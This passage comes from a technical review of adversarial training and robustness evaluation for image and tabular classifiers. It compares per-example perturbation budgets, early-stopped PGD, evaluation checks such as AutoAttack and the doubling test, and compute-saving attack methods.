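Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, raise ε during each attack and train on the first adversarial example they find. They don't store ε between epochs. This ε bounds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness the attack moves between pixels and how far. On CIFAR-10, ε starts at 0.01 and grows by 50% every five iterations, until the model misclassifies the image or 50 iterations have passed. An image first misclassified at iteration 12 has an ε of 0.0225, and the largest possible value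 is 0.38.

Wong and colleagues set ε separately for each training example to avoid a "robustness cliff", a sharp fall in accuracy just beyond the training ε, without letting "impossible" examples harm the model. At ε = 0.1, which allows an attack to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, accuracy was 76% after this training and 3% for an ordinary network. They didn't compare this with training at a fixed ε, so the gain may come from adversarial training in general.

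### Stopping the inner attack early

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which uses the same ε for every image but gives each image its own iteration count. The attack runs for at most K steps and stops τ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. When τ = K, the attack is ordinary PGD.

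The same two images can be attacked with early stopping, using ε = 8, steps of 2 levels and K = 10. The near image crosses the boundary on the second step, at 4 levels. The attack stops there if τ = 0, or at 6 levels if τ = 1, whereas ordinary PGD continues to 8. The far image never crosses, so the attack uses all ten steps and ends at 8 for any τ. Early stopping therefore reduces the near image's perturbation but doesn't increase the far image's.

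With a larger ε of 16, steps of 1.6 levels and τ = 0, the attack instead stops at 3.2 levels on the near image and 14.4 on the far one. The different iteration counts then give each image something close to its own ε.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary PGD moves many images far into another class's region, so the network must fit classes that are mixed together, which reduces its accuracy on clean images. When they plotted a small network's internal features for two classes, the classes overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD but much less when each attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

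Increasing τ beyond about 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but no longer improved robust accuracy. Early stopping also saved many gradient computations, though it saved fewer as training went on and the network became harder to fool. Early stopping also allowed a larger training ε. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training failed when ε exceeded roughly 15 levels, while the friendly versions kept higher robust accuracy.

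### Reported accuracy and later tests

The table gives the original papers' results on CIFAR-10 at a test ε of 8 levels, with each paper's figure for ordinary adversarial training in brackets.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-adaptive | 91.3% (86.9%) | 46.5% (44.8%) | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4% (85.1%) | 47.2% (46.5%) | PGD, direct and transferred |
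| Customised | 93.5% (87.3%) | 73.4% (52.7%) | PGD, 20 steps |
| Friendly, training ε = 8 | 89.3% (87.3%) | 46.1% (45.8%) | PGD, 20 steps |
| Friendly, training ε = 16 | 87.0% (87.3%) | 49.9% (45.8%) | PGD, 20 steps |

The bracketed robust accuracies range from 44.8% to 52.7%, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. Balaji and colleagues also report the same clean accuracy as 91.34% in one table and 90.67% in two others.

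Lowering a fixed ε also raises clean accuracy, so higher clean accuracy alone doesn't justify giving each example its own ε. Balaji and colleagues therefore trained models at every fixed ε from 1 to 8 levels. Their per-example method gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these models.

Its advantage depended on the test ε, however. On ImageNet, they compared it with training at a fixed ε of 16 levels, using attacks with random target classes on a ResNet-50:

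| Test ε (levels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Instance-adaptive | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

Croce and Hein tested MMA training with AutoAttack, but not the other methods in this section. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered MMA's robust accuracy from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained model kept 44.04% and also had higher clean accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, MMA did better, with 91.40% robust accuracy compared with 88.50% for the ordinary model.

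The choice of loss seems to explain most of MMA's drop on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 50.12% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 41.74% with the targeted DLR loss. The ordinary model's results under these two attacks differed by only half a point. PGD results for the other methods could also overstate their robustness.

The 73.4% for customised training is the most doubtful figure. The same model was only 61.9% accurate under an attack whose loss was a difference of scores, so the choice of loss changed the result by more than 11 points. A second version, trained with a mixed loss, was 71.7% accurate under that attack. For comparison, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) lists 62.2% under AutoAttack for a much larger network trained with 100 million generated images. Croce and Hein found five defences with reported robust accuracies of 57% to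 69% whose accuracy fell to between 27% and 37% under AutoAttack. Cheng and colleagues tested a smaller network using PGD with up to 500 steps, which lowered accuracy by about two points, but more steps can't correct an unsuitable loss.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, apply a separate budget for each example to fast adversarial training, in which the inner attack takes only one step. Using one step saves computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack and suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. They rank the images in each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class. In a batch of 128, roughly eight images with the lowest confidence receive an ε near 4 levels, roughly eight with the highest receive an ε near 12, and the rest stay at about 8.

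A CIFAR-10 model trained with a separate ε for each example had 59.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 55.4% for the earlier method that this training extends. The new method also changed the labels and added a penalty to the loss, so the separate ε may account for only part of this gain.

One-step adversarial training can still fail when the step size is adapted to each image. *SORA* (2026) reports results for ATAS, a one-step method that sets step sizes from gradient norms. ATAS had 41.9% accuracy under 10-step PGD with a training ε of 8 levels but only 12.1% with 12. Its clean accuracy stayed near 87%, so it didn't reveal the collapse. N-FGSM, a one-step method that doesn't adapt the step size, still had 37.5% PGD accuracy at 12 levels, but its clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.4%.

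### Do smaller values of ε concede the hard images?

These methods may leave the network vulnerable on hard images. If training lowers an image's ε whenever the attack succeeds, the network never learns to resist the attacks that work. A real attacker wouldn't use a smaller ε on hard images, and if those images mostly come from one class, such as cats, the gap in robustness between classes could grow. The ImageNet results at 16 levels are consistent with this concern, though the adaptive model may also have trained on many images with ε below 16.

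Balaji and colleagues reply that a fixed ε can be too large for some images. They show a CIFAR-10 bird that can be made to look like a deer by changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. A network that answers "bird" for every image within that range must misclassify the ones that look like deer, so a smaller ε is more appropriate for this example. But they show only selected images, and the average ε of 11 suggests that 8 levels is not too large for most of the training set. Their rule also lowers ε whenever the attack succeeds, whether the perturbed image really looks like another class or the network has simply made a mistake.

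Fixed-ε training can also fail on hard images. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images under an ℓ2 bound. At the end of training, 37.8% were within 0.05 of the decision boundary with a fixed ε of 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA. This is direct evidence that using a separate ε for each image can leave fewer images vulnerable to small perturbations. However, 2.5 is five times the usual ℓ2 bound, and fixed-ε training is especially likely to fail on hard images when ε is that large.

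Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a smaller ε more directly by lowering it from 8 to 4 levels for only the 1/32 of each batch with the lowest confidence. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points, and overall robust accuracy at 8 levels rose by 0.47 points under PGD and 0.41 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. These gains are small, though, and may have come from easier images while the low-confidence ones became less robust.

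Average accuracy doesn't show whether a method sacrifices robustness on hard images, because two models can each classify 45% of the test images correctly under attack without getting the same ones right. Researchers would need to compare the models image by image, preferably by the smallest perturbation that makes each model misclassify the image. If the attack is strong enough, robust accuracy does show which model withstands more attacks at a given ε.

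Even that comparison would not show whether it is reasonable to demand the same prediction everywhere within ε. Robust accuracy counts every change in the predicted label within ε as an error, even if the prediction changes from "bird" to "deer" because the image now looks like a deer. People would have to label the attacked images to determine how many of these errors are real.

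## How to choose the settings, and when a single setting is right

Anyone who runs an iterative attack has to choose ε, the step size α and the iteration count N. The differences between inputs lead to a short argument against making one choice for all of them:

1. Inputs differ in the smallest ε at which an attack can break them.
2. At a given ε, they also differ in how many iterations the attack needs.
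3. A larger ε permits more visible changes, and every iteration costs a forward and a backward pass.
4. So no single pair of ε and N is both the cheapest and the least visible for every input.

The two made-up images, for example, have different trade-off curves. The attack breaks the first at 4 levels in three steps, and the second at 6 levels in 100 steps. A shared setting that breaks both at the smallest possible ε needs ε = 6 and N = 100, which is 2 levels and 97 steps more than the first image needs.

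This argument applies only if the attack uses the full ε and N on every image. If the attack stops at its first success, ε and N become upper limits. With ε = 6 and steps of 2 levels, the first image is misclassified on the second step, at exactly 4 levels, and the two images together take 102 steps instead of 200. A stopping rule therefore provides much of the benefit of separate settings without any tuning.

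### Three objections

In an evaluation, the threat model fixes ε, so an evaluator may not raise it for an image that is hard to attack. This rule doesn't extend to the step size α or the iteration count N. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model must not restrict how the attacker searches, and that few reasonable threat models would allow 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The exception is an attacker who has to query someone else's model. The threat model can then include a query limit, and the evaluator may not raise N beyond what that limit allows.

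It can also look like cherry-picking to try several settings on each image and keep the best result. But any misclassified image within ε is a valid counterexample, however the attacker found it, and anyone can check it by running the model once. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst case for each image. Let c be 1 if the model classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let a range over the attacks and settings tried. Robust accuracy is then

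$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min_{a}\,c(a(x)) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}c(a(x))$$

Suppose two settings each break 40 of 100 images, and 25 of those images are the same. Either setting alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they break 55 images, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. Counting an image as broken if any setting breaks it can never give a higher robust accuracy than using one setting for every image. Carlini and colleagues note that, in practice, the single strongest attack often gives a robust accuracy close to this per-image figure.

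Trying several settings per image and keeping the best result is cherry-picking in two cases. The first is when comparing attacks, because an attack that tries 16 settings per image has an unfair advantage over one that tries a single setting, unless both have the same compute budget. The second is when the model has random components. If the model errs on an image 5% of the time whatever the attacker does, 20 tries will produce at least one error 64% of the time, so an evaluator should rerun the model on each apparent success.

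When compute is plentiful and the attack targets the model it was built on, the exact iteration count N matters little once it is large enough. In a transfer attack, however, extra iterations can reduce success on the second model.

More iterations also can't make an unsuitable attack effective. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested detectors of phishing web addresses, including XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees. They averaged its accuracy under attack over a range of ε. With ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, the average was 0.92 after both 20 and 200 steps. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 0.36 with only 150 queries per value of ε. A tree model's output is constant over small regions, so ZOO's estimated gradients were close to zero and its steps almost random.

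### Measuring robustness at a stated ε

The evaluator takes ε and its norm from the threat model, converts ε to the units the code uses, and checks that the attack's reach, Nα, is well above ε (or 2ε with a random start). Some recent attacks still fail this check. Rajhans and Khawarev ran PGD on a small neural network with ten steps of 0.01, at ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each input feature. The attack could change a feature by at most 0.10, so it could not reach six of the ten values. Averaged over ε, accuracy on the phishing data was 0.725 under PGD but only 0.610 under FGSM, whose single step always moves the full ε. Rajhans and Khawarev tested other step sizes and concluded that the settings caused the anomaly.

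The comparison with FGSM exposed the problem, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it as a routine test. If the iterative attack does worse than FGSM, they suggest plotting the attack's objective at each iteration for one input. The objective should improve at almost every iteration, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

The next check is to plot success rate against iterations for at least a few inputs. If the curve has not leveled off by the last step, the attack needs more iterations. Typical counts can be too low, since Carlini and colleagues cite a case that required a million iterations.

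They also propose a doubling test, which reruns the attack with twice as many iterations and checks whether it succeeds more often. Suppose robust accuracy is 52.4% after 50 iterations, 50.1% after 100, and 49.8% after both 200 and 400. Doubling from 50 or 100 iterations still lowers accuracy, but doubling from 200 does not, so 200 iterations are probably enough. The step size α should stay fixed during the test, whereas the convention α = ε/N would halve it when N doubles. Auto-PGD has to be rerun from the start, because the timing of its checkpoints depends on N.

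Passing the doubling test shows only that the attack has stopped improving. ZOO would have passed it on XGBoost at every iteration count from 20 to 100. An evaluation also needs a different kind of attack, preferably one that doesn't use gradients. It should include targeted attacks toward each wrong class as well, because these sometimes succeed where an untargeted attack fails.

Restarts show whether the starting point affects the result. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well, and that random starts can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%. They want evaluators to check at least once that restarts don't change the result much, but don't ask for restarts in every experiment. Durgule used three starts to measure robust accuracy.

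The last check is to sweep ε, raising α or N with it, and confirm that attack success never falls and that accuracy eventually reaches zero. At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale, every image can become the same grey square. The model gives that square a single label, so accuracy should be at most 10% with ten equally common classes. At a bound of 1, any image can become any other, so accuracy should be zero unless the model gives every image the same label. If accuracy levels off above these values, the attack is failing.

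The sweep tests the attack and doesn't change the ε at which the evaluator reports robustness. The report should also give the step size, iteration count, number of restarts and loss, and explain how the evaluator chose them. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a guarantee, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

### Finding each input's least change

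If the goal is to find the smallest perturbation, the evaluation measures ε for each input instead of fixing it in advance. A minimum-norm attack such as FMN, or a binary search over ε, gives the size of the smallest perturbation it finds. Here, Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the median or mean distance instead of a success rate.

Plain PGD can also find small perturbations if it starts from the original image, takes small steps and stops at its first success. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested each change separately on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and ε = 2 levels. Its small steps grow linearly during the run and add up to exactly ε. Every version succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images.

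| Attack | Average iterations | Average ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 2.53 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 2.44 |
| PGD, stopping on success | 9.9 | 1.60 |
| Small growing steps | 100 | 1.75 |
| Small growing steps, stopping on success | 56.3 | 0.86 |

Stopping on success saved about 90% of the iterations and reduced the perturbation by a third. Adding the smaller steps almost halved the perturbation again, but took nearly six times as many iterations.

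Many of those extra iterations could not have changed the result. Li and colleagues round the image to whole levels before testing it, so a change of less than half a level disappears. If the step size grows in proportion to t, the total movement after t of T steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{t(t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

With T = 100, this first reaches half a level at step 50 for ε = 2 and at step 25 for ε = 8. In a separate test at ε = 8, the attack needed only 34.2 iterations on average, and the ℓ2 perturbation was 0.89, barely larger than at ε = 2. So when an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, a larger ε can save iterations without making the change much more visible. The growing schedule matters little, since equal steps of 0.08 levels at ε = 8 gave an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.96.

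Stopping at the first success leaves the image just past the decision boundary. *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) calls the basic iterative method BIM-A when it stops there and BIM-B when it runs every iteration. An attacker who wants the image to fool a second model or survive compression will usually prefer BIM-B, because it pushes the image further past the boundary.

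### Working under a compute limit

Suppose an evaluator attacks 10,000 correctly classified images with a limit of 1,000 iterations, and that 6,000 of them break after an average of four steps. The cost depends on when each run stops:

| Stopping rule | Calculation | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Always run 1,000 steps | 10,000 × 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Stop on success | 6,000 × 4 + 4,000 × 1,000 | 4,024,000 |
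| Also stop resistant images after an average of 90 steps | 6,000 × 4 + 4,000 × 90 | 384,000 |

The last rule takes 26 times less computation than the first. It relies on cycle detection, which Doldo and colleagues used to stop resistant runs early without changing robust accuracy. The 90 steps must be an average over runs that have started to cycle. A fixed cut-off at step 90 would take about the same computation but would miss any image on which the attack succeeds later. On a model where runs seldom cycle, the total stays near 4 million.

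Even under the rule that uses the fewest iterations, resistant images account for 94% of them. Halving the average iteration count for the easy images would save only 12,000 iterations, so tuning settings for them is hardly worthwhile. The iterations saved by the rule are better used for restarts. Ten runs on each of the 4,000 resistant images would bring the total to about 3.6 million iterations, still fewer than a single run that stops only on success would use.

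These figures hold only if a finished image stops using compute. Attack code usually processes images in batches, so one resistant image can keep a whole batch running. Li and colleagues therefore remove finished images from later iterations.

If the compute budget is too small even for this, the evaluator can attack every image for about ten steps, then raise the step limit in stages for images that haven't yet been fooled. Plain PGD can resume from its last point, so the early steps aren't wasted. When comparing several models, high drift after ten steps can help identify which ones need longer attacks. One start is enough for this, because Huang and colleagues found that ranking 20 encoders by drift gave almost the same order with one start as with five (a rank correlation above 0.97). An evaluator with several attacks can also divide the queries among them.

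### Saving compute layer by layer

Reducing N saves compute crudely, because it removes whole passes through the network. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) instead skip individual layers whose inputs have hardly changed since the previous iteration. They first measured these changes during an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Between the first and fourth measurements, the relative change fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the last layer and from 1.2% to 0.7% in the first.

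The Spiking-PGD attack recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a threshold, and otherwise reuses the old output. Ordinary backpropagation would treat a reused output as a constant and return a zero gradient, so the attack passes an approximate gradient through the layer.

A 20-step attack on an 18-layer network involves 360 layer computations. If all layers take the same compute, 30% of the total is enough for six complete iterations, or for 20 iterations that recompute an average of 5.4 layers each. Hou and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer plan is at least as strong as the best early stop with the same compute, because stopping early is one such plan. The proof doesn't show that a simple threshold finds a good plan, so the case for Spiking-PGD depends on the experiments.

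In those experiments, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks with equal compute on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the gap was widest when compute was most limited. Cutting compute weakened the attack less at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, because smaller perturbations change the layers less. An attacker using a small ε can therefore cut more compute for the same loss of strength.

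Hou and colleagues also used the method in adversarial training, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and then recovered. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of ordinary adversarial training, with under 30% of the computation.

The attack may save less running time than these figures suggest, because Hou and colleagues measure workload by the share of full layer computations, and a reused layer still needs a backward computation. The threshold rule also compares each input only with the one just before it, so many small changes can add up without triggering an update. If the first layer of a simple chain of layers never passes the threshold, no later layer changes either. Every step then follows the gradient from the first iteration, so the attack amounts to a single large step.

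### When ε matters more than iterations

A small sweep can show which setting is worth tuning. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran one in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, using tables of phishing addresses, loan applications and intensive-care patients. Their attack runs a variant of PGD, normally for 10 iterations, and then a slower genetic search for 100. They tested ε and each iteration count at half the default, the default and double the default.

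On conventional models, the perturbation budget ε had a drastic effect on robust accuracy, while the number of gradient iterations had little effect. The number of search iterations mattered mainly for the phishing data and the two tree-based models. So for most of these models, testing several values of ε is more informative than running more gradient steps.

Gradient iterations had a weak effect partly because Djilani and colleagues varied them inside the combined attack, where the genetic search could still break rows that a shorter gradient attack had missed. Gradient iterations might matter more in an attack that has no search stage.

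The pattern also differed for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two pretrained models that classify new rows using labelled examples supplied with them. Doubling ε from 0.5 to 1.0 hardly changed their robust accuracy except on the intensive-care data. On the phishing data, raising the number of search iterations from 50 to 200 cut their robust accuracy by more than half. An evaluator who focused on ε because of the conventional models' results would have badly overestimated the robustness of these two.

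### When one setting is enough

A single ε is right whenever the threat model states one, and every model in a comparison should be tested at the same value. The case for a single α and N is weaker. Carlini and colleagues object to running existing attacks with their default settings, because those settings were developed on earlier defences and may not suit a new one. Using the same α and N for every model can therefore make a model look more robust just because the settings suit it poorly. It is fairer to attack each model with the same compute budget and report the strongest result for each input.

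One shared setting makes sense for a first screening of many models, as long as nobody treats the ranking as final. It is also reasonable when nearly all inputs behave alike, for example when ε is so large that ten steps succeed on almost every image. It also suits small jobs, where searching for a better setting can take more computation than it saves. For example, attacking 1,000 images for 100 steps takes at most 100,000 gradient evaluations, while trying ten other settings for 20 steps each on the same images could take 200,000.
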